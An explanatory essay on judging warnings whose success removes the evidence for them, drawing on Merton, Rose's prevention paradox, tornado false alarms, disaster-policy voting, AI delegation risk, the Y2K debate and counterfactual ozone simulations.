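# Self-defeating warnings: how to judge AI risk alerts when acting on them removes the evidence

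## Why a warning that works can look wrong

In the twentieth century, writers warned that population growth would lead to mass starvation. According to Econlib, an online library of economics, those warnings helped spur the advances in farming that have since made such a famine unlikely. If this account is right, the forecasts failed partly because people took them seriously, though anyone who compares them with the outcome will mark them as wrong.

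A self-defeating warning prompts action that prevents the predicted harm, so the prediction fails. The result is a quiet outcome, a period in which the predicted harm does not occur. A quiet outcome also follows a false alarm, which is a warning of a harm that would not have occurred even without action. To tell the two apart, people would need to know the counterfactual, or what would have happened if nobody had given the warning or acted on it, and nobody can observe that directly. This difficulty now affects warnings about artificial intelligence, because some of them lead companies and governments to act, and people must then decide how much to trust the same forecasters next time.

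### Merton's suicidal prophecy

The sociologist Robert K. Merton described the pattern in a 1936 article on why deliberate social action so often has unintended consequences. One reason, Merton argued, is that a public prediction becomes part of the situation it describes. His example was Karl Marx's forecast of growing misery among workers. Socialist agitation based on that forecast helped workers organise and bargain collectively, which slowed the decline Marx had predicted.

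Merton described the better-known half of the idea twelve years later, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He imagined a solvent bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the rush makes the rumour true. Merton discussed the opposite case only in a footnote, where he used the name "suicidal prophecy" for a prophecy that changes people's behaviour so much that it fails to come true.

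Merton also noticed that the record of a self-fulfilling prophecy is misleading, because the person who spread the rumour can cite the bank's failure as proof of having been right all along. A self-defeating warning invites the opposite mistake, since a critic can cite the absence of famine as proof that the forecasters were wrong. Both outcomes are real, but they are poor evidence of what would have happened if everyone had kept quiet.

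Merton stipulated that the bank was sound, so readers of his parable know what would have happened without the rumor, but they don't know what would have happened without a real warning. Calling a warning self-defeating claims that the harm would otherwise have occurred, and that claim needs its own evidence. Without this requirement, anyone whose prediction failed could excuse it by calling it self-defeating.

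### Two meanings of "prevention paradox"

The preparedness paradox is the tendency to judge a threat small because preparation kept the damage small. Observers make this error, often after a self-defeating warning. Many people call it the prevention paradox. That usage spread during the COVID-19 pandemic, when people questioned restrictions because the predicted spread of the disease had not occurred, but it is much older. According to The Conversation's *The rule of rescue*, Simon Chapman, a public-health researcher, dates a line about the "paradox of prevention" to a 1996 piece in the British Medical Journal. Sydney University Press' *The paradox of prevention* gives the line in full: prevention "succeeds when nothing happens".

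Geoffrey Rose, the epidemiologist who formulated the prevention paradox in 1981 and restated it in 1985, meant something else by it. His point was that a measure that greatly helps a population may offer little to each person who takes part. He illustrated this with figures on Down's syndrome. Mothers under 30 had a low risk, about 0.7 per 1,000 births, but accounted for 51% of the cases because they had 78% of the babies. Mothers aged 40 and over had at least eighteen times the risk but accounted for only 13% of the cases. When most cases of a condition come from the large low-risk group, a programme aimed only at people in obvious danger will miss most of them, while a programme for everyone must ask many people to go to some trouble over a risk that was never likely to affect them. Rose counted immunisation and seat belts among such measures.

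The preparedness paradox would disappear if people could see what would have happened had nobody prepared, but Rose's paradox would remain. A driver could know exactly how many lives seat belts save each year and still be right that today's journey would almost certainly be safe without one. In 1985 Rose did remark that success in preventive medicine is a non-event, which is close to the popular sense of Rose's paradox, but the remark was meant to explain why doctors lose heart.

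### What a quiet outcome is worth as evidence

Suppose that someone gave a warning, people acted on it and the harm did not occur. At least four histories fit those facts:

- The threat was real and the action worked.
- The threat was never real.
- The threat was real but luck intervened, as when a hurricane heading for a city turns out to sea.
- Something other than the action removed the threat.

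The famine forecasts could fit more than one of these. The warnings may have brought plant breeders more money and made them work harder, or breeders might have raised yields just as much without them, for commercial and scientific reasons.

A warning is self-defeating only in the history where the action prevented the harm. In the other three, the harm would not have happened even without action, so all three are strictly false alarms. But they reflect differently on the forecaster. A meteorologist who gave a 60% chance that a hurricane would strike did nothing wrong if it turned away, while one who mistook a clear sky for a storm made an error.

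How much, then, should a quiet outcome change anyone's mind? Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an answer. Let *p* be the probability, before the outcome, that the threat is real. Let *q* be the probability of a quiet outcome if the threat is real. If the threat is not real, a quiet outcome is certain. After a quiet outcome, the probability that the threat was real is

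*pq* / (*pq* + 1 − *p*)

If the threat is initially as likely to be real as not (*p* = 0.5) and the action stops a real threat 95% of the time (*q* = 0.95), the formula gives 0.475 / 0.975, or about 49%. Seeing no harm after the action lowers the estimate by roughly one percentage point. The more effective the action is, the less people learn from the absence of harm. If the action always works, *q* equals 1 and the estimate stays at exactly 50%.

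An untreated comparison is a place, group or system that faced the same threat but did not act. Suppose that under a real threat it would have only a 20% chance of escaping harm, through luck or some outside cause. If no harm occurs there, the formula gives 0.1 / 0.6, so the probability that the threat was real falls from 50% to about 17%. If harm does occur, the probability rises to 100%, because in this simple model only a real threat can produce the harm.

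The same sum for people who start from different places shows why arguments over a quiet outcome tend not to end:

| Belief beforehand that the threat is real | After quiet where people acted | After quiet where nobody acted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% | 2% |
| 50% | 49% | 17% |
| 90% | 89.5% | 64% |

A sceptic who began with a 10% belief that the threat was real and a defender who began at 90% can both reasonably keep their views almost unchanged after looking at the place that acted. Quiet in one untreated place should noticeably lower the defender's confidence, but would still leave the threat more likely real than not. Quiet in three independent untreated places would bring the defender down to about 7%.

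So most of the evidence comes from places that did not act. Its strength depends on a few conditions, and most disputes about particular cases are about whether they hold. The places compared must have faced the same threat. What happened in a country with few computers is weak evidence about whether richer countries needed their spending on the Y2K bug, a fault in how computers stored dates. The place that did not act must also not have benefited from other people's action, as an unvaccinated child does in a school where most children are vaccinated. If it did benefit, its chance of avoiding harm under a real threat is well above 20%, so the absence of harm there is weaker evidence that the threat was not real.

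Comparing treated places with untreated ones also can't distinguish a threat that some outside cause removed everywhere from one that never existed, because the untreated places stay unharmed in both cases. To tell these cases apart, investigators have to show what would have done the damage and what stopped it.

### Tornado warnings and the difference between hazard and harm

Tornado forecasters avoid most of this difficulty because their warnings reduce the harm without changing the hazard. The hazard is the thing that can do damage, here the tornado, and the harm is the damage it does to people and property. A warning sends people into shelters but doesn't affect whether a tornado forms. Merton similarly noted that predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't change its orbit.

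Forecasters can therefore check, after every warning, whether a tornado touched down in the area and period that the warning covered. The false-alarm ratio is the share of warnings with no tornado. Precision is the share of warnings followed by the predicted event, so it equals one minus the false-alarm ratio. In the United States, the false-alarm ratio over one five-year period was 74%, so precision was 26%. Because warnings can't prevent tornadoes, prevention can't explain these false alarms.

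A record like that also lets researchers study how frequent false alarms affect people. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) ran a regression on casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 to test whether tornadoes killed or injured more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false alarms. With other factors held constant, a false-alarm ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries. The national ratio fell over the period, which they estimated reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

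Forecasters therefore face a tradeoff, because warning more readily catches more tornadoes but also raises more false alarms. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and warning time had effects on casualties of about equal size. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not save lives simply by accepting more of one kind of error to reduce the other. Kevin Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor (*Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*) that forecasters had since raised their threshold for issuing a warning. He saw merit in having fewer false alarms, despite the obvious risk of missing a storm.

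The usual explanation for the casualty figures is that people stop listening, as the villagers did to the boy who cried wolf. Regional casualty data cannot establish this because they do not record what people did when they heard a siren. Surveys have produced conflicting results. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether residents of the southeastern United States took protective action. Residents' impressions of the ratio were unrelated to the actual ratio, and those who thought false alarms were more common were, unexpectedly, more likely to take shelter. Other surveys have found that the actual ratio does predict how people respond. The link between false alarms and casualties has good statistical support, but the reason for it is still unresolved.

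If people do discount a source after a run of false alarms, self-defeating warnings pose a worse problem than tornado warnings. A tornado forecaster loses credibility through real errors. When acting on a warning removes the hazard, even a successful warning could hurt the forecaster's credibility, because it goes into the record as another predicted disaster that never happened.

### What voters reward

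A misread record can also distort what governments spend money on. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) asked whether American voters reward presidents for preparing for disasters or only for cleaning up afterwards. They used data from 3,141 US counties outside Alaska for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated federal spending on relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They tested how each kind of spending in the three years before an election was related to the vote share of the president's party. Their regressions controlled for each county's lasting political leanings and for national swings in each election, so the results rest on changes within counties.

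When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a head, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The indifference was expensive. Healy and Malhotra estimated that 1% more preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced disaster damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle and preparedness spending over two cycles only $670 million, so a 1% increase cost $6.7 million and prevented about $49 million of damage, or $7.37 for each dollar in a single cycle. Their estimate rises to about $15 when it includes the benefits of later years, after allowing for interest and for wear on flood walls and similar projects. The single-cycle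 figure is imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13, though even the bottom of that range exceeds the dollar spent. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government nevertheless spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra listed five possible reasons for their result. One was the preparedness paradox, in which voters overlook the floods that did not happen, but their own tests favoured a different reason. When they split the spending by who received it, they found that voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals. Collective relief, such as grants to local governments for clearing debris, won the president's party no extra votes, even though anyone could see the debris being cleared. Voters may simply like receiving money themselves. The decisive test would be whether voters reward preparedness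 money paid directly to individuals, but the estimate for that was too imprecise to settle the question.

A later study, *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024), disputes that voters are indifferent to prevention. Gilens and colleagues pointed out that election returns measure what voters reward, not what they want, so they asked Americans directly in two large national surveys. Large majorities supported more spending on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or cuts elsewhere. Respondents preferred prevention to relief and rewarded hypothetical candidates more for it. To check whether people vote the way they answer surveys, the researchers also looked at ballot measures on disaster prevention and found that these passed as often as other measures.

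Differences in what people know may reconcile the two sets of findings. Survey respondents and people voting on a ballot measure have the prevention policy described to them. Voters in a presidential election may never have heard that their county got a new flood wall, but they are more likely to know about relief because it follows a disaster that was on the news. Gilens and colleagues suggest this lack of information as one explanation for why voters don't reward prevention. If they are right, people can value prevention once they are told about it, and the preparedness paradox is partly a result of poor publicity and record-keeping, which are easier to fix than a basic human tendency to undervalue prevention.

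### Structural risk and delegation

Some warnings about AI, like tornado warnings, concern a specific event that someone can later look for, such as a particular model helping a criminal break into a computer system, but others do not. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe (2019) argued that the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse considers only the last step in a chain of causes, either the system that misbehaved or the person who abused it. They proposed also considering structural risk, which is harm that arises from how AI changes institutions and incentives, not from a single malfunction or misuse. An important source of structural risk is delegation, in which people hand over to AI systems decisions or tasks they used to perform themselves. A bank that lets software decide on loans, or a ministry that lets it sort asylum claims, may have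 good reasons each time and may see no malfunction. The warning is that many such choices together could leave people unable to understand, contest or take back decisions that matter to them. Delegation can be measured, for instance by the share of decisions that a person still reviews. Unlike a tornado, however, the hazard itself will shrink along with the harm if people heed the warning, because they will delegate less.

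## The Y2K bug: comparing those who prepared with those who did not

The whole world faced the Y2K bug on the same date, but some countries and firms did much less about it than others. Sceptics remember a panic over nothing, while many of the people who did the repairs remember preventing a disaster. The uneven preparation makes it possible to test both accounts, though the places that did little are a weaker control group than they first appear.

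### The fault, the forecasts and the bill

In the 1960s and 1970s computer memory was expensive, so programmers stored years as two digits and wrote programs that treated every year as beginning with 19. This worked for dates in the 1900s, but a program that sorted, compared or subtracted years could go wrong once a date fell in 2000, because 00 comes before 99. Some programs made similar errors years earlier. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes a 104-year-old American woman who was invited in 1992 to join a class of four-year-olds because her birth year was recorded as "88".

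Programmers had two main ways to fix the bug. They could expand every year to four digits, which meant changing programs, files and all connected systems together. Or they could keep two digits and have the program read, say, 00 to 19 as the 2000s and 20 to 99 as the 1900s. The second fix was cheaper, but it only postponed the problem.

The Y2K bug worried people because, unlike ordinary software bugs, it might make a great many systems fail at once and bring each other down. They worried most about embedded systems, the small processors inside lifts, power stations and oil platforms, because nobody knew how many of them used the date. The more extreme forecasters expected society to collapse, but in February 1999 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem (1999) told colleagues that it could not predict what would happen because the data did not exist.

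Estimates of what the world spent usually run from $300 billion to $500 billion, but Thomas, who gives that range, says the evidence for it is poor. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, attributes the $500 billion figure to a Newsweek journalist and cites an estimate of $320 billion from the market-research firm IDC. John Koskinen, who coordinated the US government's preparations, called the early estimates "pretty much guesses" in the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000). He preferred $200 billion, which was also a rough estimate. He started with an official estimate of $100 billion for the United States and assumed that this was about half the world's total. The firmest figure is the $8.5 billion that the US federal government spent on its own systems.

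The usual figure for Australia, A$12 billion, is no better. Kingsford and Dunn collected earlier estimates ranging from A$3 billion to A$10 billion. The economist John Quiggin uses the A$12 billion figure to criticise the spending, but even he suspects it is too high, because the federal government prepared more systematically than most and spent only A$544 million on its programme.

All these totals overstate the cost of heeding the warning, because they also include money that organisations would have spent anyway. Koskinen thought that federal agencies had taken the chance to get rid of old systems instead of repairing them in 20% to 25% of cases, and many companies brought forward purchases they had planned for the next two or three years.

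### Quiggin's case against the spending

Before the date, Quiggin had written newspaper articles calling the fears exaggerated. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he argued that some of the work had prevented minor problems but that most of the money was wasted. His main evidence was that those who had done little to prepare had little trouble. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and its head estimated late that year that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Eastern Europe and poorer countries almost entirely ignored it. In November 1999 Taskforce 2000, a British awareness-raising body, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year, and the American and Australian governments planned to withdraw non-essential embassy staff from some unprepared countries. Midnight then passed across Europe without serious trouble.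 Schools and small firms that had not prepared also reopened in January with few problems.

Quiggin also argued that people could have foreseen this. A working-paper version of *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin 2004) notes that the consultancy Gartner, which had done much to spread concern, expected 35% of failures during 1999, only 10% on 1 January 2000 and 55% over the rest of 2000. Some failures would come before 2000 because many organisations began their 2000 financial year in 1999 and many programs calculate with future dates. Yet nobody reported a failure in a critical system during 1999. If Gartner's split was right, 2000 would bring about twice as many failures as 1999, which implied no critical failures in 2000 either.

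A count of zero is weaker evidence than that sum suggests. If failures occur independently and the expected number for 1999 was three, there was about a 5% chance of seeing none. Under Gartner's split, which was itself a guess, three failures in 1999 would mean five or six the following year. That is far from collapse, so the count of zero was still strong evidence against the catastrophic forecasts. It was weaker evidence about what would have happened without repairs, because many organisations had already been repairing their systems for years.

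It also came too late to save most of the money. IDC put American spending at $134 billion in total and $34 billion for 1999. If those figures are comparable, about three-quarters of the money had been spent before that year began, so even decisive evidence in 1999 could have saved at most a quarter of it.

For most systems, Quiggin would have preferred "fix on failure", which means repairing faults only after they appear. Organisations deal with most software bugs this way, and they already had manual procedures for when computers were down. Dangerous equipment usually had a backup or a safe way to fail, such as level-crossing gates that drop shut when the power goes out. Quiggin made an exception for a few "mission-critical" systems that had to run continuously.

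No one checked afterwards whether the cheaper course would have worked. Australia's report on its programme ran to 17 pages and did not compare costs and benefits. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, the American coordinating body that Koskinen chaired, produced about 30 pages, mostly on its own activities. Most of the people who defended the effort had run it or sold services for it, like Thomas, who led the consultancy Deloitte's international Y2K services. Quiggin had a published prediction to vindicate. Twenty-five years later, he remarked in *Y2K* that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

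### Were the unprepared really unprepared?

Defenders of the preparations reply that less computerised countries were less exposed to the bug. Koskinen told the Office of International Information Programs that many power and telephone systems in developing countries still ran on analogue controls, which the fault did not affect. Quiggin accepted this for very poor countries but called it absurd for Italy, where computers were widespread. He added that countries still relying on old mainframes should have suffered most, because those machines were supposed to contain the faulty code.

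Quiggin is right about Italy's exposure, but Italy did more than its reputation suggests. Thomas reproduces IDC's estimate that Italy spent $2.5 billion in 1999. Divided by the number of telephone lines, a rough stand-in for the number of computers, that is $97 a line, against $195 in the United States. Italy therefore prepared about half as much as the United States, and did so late. Robin Guenier, the director of Taskforce 2000, made a similar point in March 2000 in *Y2K aftermath* (Guenier 2000). He said that the Italian and Spanish governments had been less publicly active than others but that their large companies had certainly not ignored the bug. This correction is reasonable, but it would have been more useful four months earlier, when Taskforce 2000 was telling travellers to stay away from Italy.

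Other countries did much less than Italy. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations and the World Bank had set up to help governments share information, told critics that spending varied less after adjusting for the number of computers. But its own adjusted index still ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. Even if Bulgaria's systems were simpler and its figures incomplete, a gap that wide means that many countries did spend very little.

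### How spillover spoils the comparison

Those countries may still have benefited from work done elsewhere. Spillover, as this is called, could have happened in several ways:

- **Patches.** The Conversation puts most weight on these. When a software company corrected a product for its worried customers, the corrected version also went to customers who had never asked for it.
- **Few suppliers.** According to *Why The Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, an account of a conference held after the date, only six to eight manufacturers made the control systems that balance loads in power and water networks. A handful of companies could therefore fix much of the world's most worrying equipment.
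- **Cheaper tools.** In 1996 repairing a line of mainframe code cost $1 to $2, and experts expected the price to pass $4 by 1998. The International Y2K Cooperation Center reported that it fell to a few cents instead, because automated tools became so good.
- **Knowing what to ignore.** Koskinen's favourite example was lifts. Early starters spent about a year testing them and found no problem, so late starters could leave them alone.
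- **Direct help.** The American electronics company Motorola helped its Asian suppliers find faults, and it paid for support staff who kept paging and radio networks running in Italy over the new year, according to *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*.

Because of spillover, comparing Italy with Australia tells us only roughly what extra preparation in one country achieved while the rest of the world was also preparing. To judge the threat itself, we would need to know what would have happened if nobody had prepared, and no country was in that position. The lack of serious trouble in countries that did little is therefore weaker evidence that the threat was small, just as an unvaccinated child staying healthy in a vaccinated school is weak evidence that the disease is mild.

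One of Quiggin's two answers to this was that "piggybacking", as he called it, does not fit the official story, in which organisations had to check vast numbers of individual devices. This answer is stronger against some kinds of spillover than others. A patch for a commercial accounting package protects everyone who installs it, but no outside patch could repair a program that a company had written for itself. Late starters could buy better tools for such programs, but they still had to use them. If spillover explains why so little went wrong, unrepaired in-house software should have failed in 2000 even where packaged software did not. Nobody seems to have compared the two systematically.

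Quiggin also answered by asking why Australia had not copied the piggybackers. That might have been cheapest for Australia alone, but it could not have worked for everyone, because somebody had to write the patches and find out that lifts were safe. Koskinen said that if everyone had waited until early 1999, the big banks would never have finished. The US government had begun coordinated work in 1995 and was still repairing systems in mid-1999. Quiggin's question is a good one about who should have paid, but it leaves open whether the threat was real, and if anything it implies that there was something worth copying.

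### Glitches, tests and the Sheffield screening errors

Because the comparison between countries is so murky, evidence about the fault itself is more useful. In its final report, which Quiggin quotes, the President's Council wrote that surveys taken before the date had found that more than 70% of companies had already had Y2K glitches, almost all of them unknown to the public. Some people took this as proof of how widespread the fault was, according to the Council, but the Council itself concluded that companies could fix most Y2K problems without inconveniencing anyone. Quiggin went further and argued that if companies had met the bug and quietly corrected it, fix on failure had worked. These readings are compatible, since the fault was common and most of its effects were easy to fix.

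Engineers could also nearly observe the counterfactual by setting a system's clock forward and watching what happened. Thomas collected several results. When the carmaker Chrysler did this at one of its plants in 1997, the security system locked and nobody could get in or out. A Swedish nuclear utility tried it in 1998 and its computers shut the reactor down. The British defence ministry found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. People tend to repeat the alarming results, so the food company Kraft's complete count is a useful corrective. Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 10% used dates. About 4% of those had a fault, or three or four controllers in the whole company.

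Similar testing elsewhere removed much of the fear about embedded systems. According to the Senate Special Committee, forecasters had expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips to fail, but by the last quarter of 1999 they had cut this to 0.001%. Quiggin had reached a similar conclusion by reasoning that a device that depended on the right date would already fail whenever somebody changed its battery.

The tests therefore support a modest version of the warning, in which many business systems and a few industrial ones would have failed or produced wrong results without repair. They do not support the prediction people feared most, that one failure would set off many others. The Swedish reactor, for example, shut down, as engineers want a reactor to do when something goes wrong.

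The failures that followed the date also fit that modest version. Thomas lists credit cards charged repeatedly for the same purchase, and a video shop in New York State that billed a customer $91,250 for a rental supposedly 100 years overdue. A botched Y2K repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. There were certainly more such faults than the official record suggests. The Senate Special Committee noted that 32 countries, including Australia and Britain, had reported no incidents to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, even though reliable news services had reported incidents in those countries. But a country can hide a billing error much more easily than a failed power grid, so under-reporting cannot justify the worst forecasts.

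The best-documented serious harm happened at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield, England. Its laboratory used a program to estimate each pregnant woman's risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, which rises with the mother's age. From January 2000 the program miscalculated ages. Chozos reconstructed the events from the official inquiry in *Error handling in NHS screening programmes*. Within two weeks a nurse at another hospital noticed too few high-risk results and telephoned the laboratory several times. The person who had tested the program for Y2K faults said everything was fine. A midwife at a third hospital later raised the same concern, also without success until May, when a laboratory worker corrected two birth dates and saw that the risk figures did not change. The program's maintainer found and fixed the bug within 37 minutes of looking at it.

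By then the laboratory had told 158 high-risk women that they were at low risk. Chozos counts two births of children with Down's syndrome and two late abortions among these women. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*, which covers the same inquiry, gives four births and two late abortions. Both accounts describe the same error, but the number of births remains uncertain.

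The Sheffield case is a serious problem for fix on failure, which only works if somebody notices the failure. The program kept producing plausible numbers instead of stopping, which would have drawn attention. Quiggin's exception for systems that must run continuously might not have covered it, since the laboratory could have managed without the program for a day. A better exception would cover systems whose errors are hard to spot and impossible to undo. The case does not vindicate the official programme either. The hospital had tested the program, and its confidence in the test was one reason staff dismissed the nurse's concerns. The laboratory's own staff had written the software, so there was also no supplier whose patch might have fixed it.

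### The charge that no outcome could prove the warners wrong

Quiggin thought incentives explained why so few people questioned the spending. A manager who argued for fixing systems only after they failed would gain little if this saved money, but would take the blame, and perhaps face a lawsuit, if anything broke. Arguing for repairing everything carried almost no risk, because the repairs could always be credited if nothing went wrong. Consistent with this explanation, Umpleby reports that the manager of a large British Y2K project privately expected small effects but did not tell senior managers, whose commitment the project needed.

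Officials claimed credit early. At 9:30 p.m. on 31 December, before the new year had reached Washington, US energy secretary Bill Richardson said the danger "was not hyped" (Nextgov, 1999).

The same complaint applies to every appeal to the preparedness paradox. The warner can claim to have been right if the harm comes and to have prevented it if it does not. A homeopath could defend a cold remedy in the same way. Because this reasoning fits either outcome, we learn nothing about the world from it.

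A warner can escape this trap by saying in advance what will happen to those who do not prepare. The prediction has to specify the harm, where it will occur and in what period, so that others can check it. It also has to allow for spillover, in which unprepared firms benefit from repairs made by others. In 1998, for instance, a careful warner might have written that firms using packaged software would mostly be safe once suppliers had issued patches, but that many unrepaired in-house payroll and billing programs would give wrong results within three months of 1 January 2000. If those programs had run perfectly, the warner would have had to admit the mistake.

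Some people who warned about Y2K made predictions that could be refuted. Shortly before the date, Koskinen said he was very worried about small businesses relying on fix on failure, and that in the worst case some would go under. The Christian Science Monitor's *The challenge of Y2K* reported this alongside a survey in which more than half of the small firms with some exposure, perhaps 1.5 million employers, planned to ignore the threat. The travel warnings and embassy plans were also predictions of a kind. Almost none of the trouble came, so the warnings about the unprepared largely failed.

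Defenders explained the failure by spillover, less reliance on computers and a burst of late repairs. Some of these explanations are well supported, for example by the fall in the price of repairs. But most came after the event, from people who had predicted something else, so they deserve less credit than if they had been offered in 1998. Official forecasters did better towards the end. The International Y2K Cooperation Center published three reports from September 1999 onwards that predicted few, if any, serious disruptions.

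### Being right about the threat and being right to act

Even if the sceptics are right that the threat was much smaller than it seemed, spending the money might still have been sensible, because people had to decide before they knew. Guenier conceded that the bug may have been less dangerous than it looked and compared the spending to fire insurance, which nobody regrets buying just because the house is still standing. But insurance can cost too much, even for a house that might burn down.

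A simple rule makes this precise. Spending is justified if the fall in the probability of the loss, multiplied by the size of the loss, is greater than the cost:

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *C*

Here *p*₀ is the probability of the loss without the spending, *p*₁ is the probability with it, *L* is the loss and *C* is the cost. If the world spent $300 billion to avoid a possible loss of $3 trillion, the spending had to cut the chance of that loss by ten percentage points to break even. The table gives the cut needed for other values.

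| Cost of preparing | Loss of $1 trillion | Loss of $3 trillion | Loss of $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 20 points | 6.7 points | 2 points |
| $300 billion | 30 points | 10 points | 3 points |
| $500 billion | 50 points | 16.7 points | 5 points |

The probabilities must be ones that people could reasonably have held at the time. In 1998, nobody knew how many embedded chips would fail, and banks had found millions of lines of faulty code. It was plausible then that preparation would cut the chance of a multi-trillion-dollar loss by ten percentage points, although that estimate was not based on measurement. The rule cannot settle the argument over Y2K, but it shows that a quiet outcome does not prove the money was wasted, and that a real threat is not enough to justify the spending.

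The rule can also hide waste when it is applied to the whole programme. Suppose that repairing only the critical systems would have cost $100 billion and cut the chance of a $3 trillion loss from 13% to 3%, and that repairing everything else would have cost another $200 billion and cut the chance further, to 2%. The full programme passes because it costs $300 billion and avoids an expected loss of $330 billion, but the last $200 billion accounts for only $30 billion of that avoided loss. Quiggin believes something close to this happened. In *Y2K* he agrees that it was important to fix mission-critical systems, but objects to the money spent checking microwave ovens.

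The calculation also needs to be redone whenever the evidence changes. Guenier knew of no major organisation that had scaled its project down as it learned more, and took this as a sign that people stayed uncertain to the end. But over 1999 the expected failure rate of embedded chips fell by a factor of at least 2,000. If no one cut back even their work on chips, the incentives Quiggin described are a more likely reason than uncertainty.

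## The ozone layer: simulating the world without the treaty

Spillover blurred the comparison between countries that prepared for Y2K and countries that did not, and it makes such a comparison impossible for the ozone layer. Winds carry chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that damage the layer, around the whole planet, so a country that kept making them lost no more ozone than a neighbour that stopped. Atmospheric scientists therefore simulated a world without the treaty.

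In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about CFCs, which were then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. They proposed that the gases would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and free their chlorine. The stratosphere holds about 90% of the atmosphere's ozone, according to *Stratospheric Ozone* (Steinbrecht, Weber and colleagues, 2026). A chlorine atom destroys ozone in a cycle of reactions that leaves the atom intact, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn and skin cancer would reach the ground.

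In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly a third, a loss now known as the ozone hole. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and later tightened it from a partial cut to an almost complete ban. Countries have now phased out more than 99% of the production and consumption of the chemicals it controls, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2025). The severe worldwide ozone losses that scientists had feared did not happen.

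### How the model supplied the missing comparison

In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) asked whether modern models would produce the ozone losses people feared in the 1980s. Their model divides the atmosphere into boxes of 2 degrees of latitude by 2.5 degrees of longitude, stacked in 55 layers up to 80 km. It repeatedly calculates the sunlight, temperature, winds and chemical reactions in each box, and moves 35 gases between boxes.

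These calculations have to run together because ozone absorbs sunlight and so warms the stratosphere. When ozone disappears, the air cools, which changes the winds and the speed of the reactions, and these in turn change the ozone. Michael Prather and colleagues had run a similar simulation in 1996 with fixed winds. They stopped it when ozone loss reached 10%, because a loss that large would have changed the winds.

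Newman and colleagues ran their model under four histories:

- **Past:** the emissions that actually occurred up to 2004, so that they could check the results against measurements.
- **Future with the treaty:** the emissions expected under the Montreal Protocol.
- **Fixed chlorine:** chlorine held at its 1960 level.
- **World avoided:** production of CFCs and related chemicals growing by 3% every year from 1974.

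In the simulated world without the treaty, the planet lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units, and 100 units would make a layer 1 mm thick at ground-level pressure. The global average fell from about 315 units in 1974 to about 110 in 2065. Shortly before 2040 it fell below 220, the level that marks the edge of the Antarctic ozone hole, so the average for the whole planet would have been low enough to count as an ozone hole. By 2065, fair-skinned people in the northern middle latitudes would have burned in about five minutes at noon in midsummer, instead of about fifteen.

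In the simulation, ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere barely changed until about 2052 and was almost gone by 2058. Rising air had slowly cooled the region until it was cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole. As those reactions destroyed ozone, the air absorbed less sunlight and cooled further, which sped up the destruction.

Newman and colleagues repeated the simulation with a simpler two-dimensional model. The two models agreed closely after 2000, and both produced the tropical collapse. The agreement makes a programming error or a quirk of one model's winds less likely. Both models assumed the same 3% growth in emissions, so their agreement is not evidence for that assumption.

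They also listed several limitations. They took sea temperatures from a different simulation, which didn't include the extra warming that so many CFCs, as greenhouse gases, would have caused. They left out chemistry in the lower atmosphere. They also fixed the concentrations of CFCs at the ground in advance, although the faster air circulation in their simulated world would have destroyed the gases sooner, so the late ozone losses are probably somewhat too large.

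### Was 3% growth realistic?

A growth rate of 3% a year was cautious compared with earlier figures. CFC production had grown by 12% to 17% a year up to 1974, and Prather's group had assumed roughly 5% to 7%. A rate of 3% is also close to the long-run growth of the world economy. But compounded, it would raise production to almost four times its 1974 level by 2020 and almost fifteen times by 2065, and nobody can know whether demand for products such as refrigerators and spray cans would have grown that much.

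The simulation is useful even if its 3% growth rate is too high, because its ozone loss rises roughly in proportion to chlorine, so a reader can look up the loss for a lower amount of chlorine. Slower growth would delay the damage but not prevent it. At 1.5% growth, for example, production in 2065 would only match the simulation's level for 2020. The ozone loss in 2065 would still be greater than the 17% simulated for 2020, because the gases last for decades and would have had longer to build up, but it would be well below the 67% simulated for 2065.

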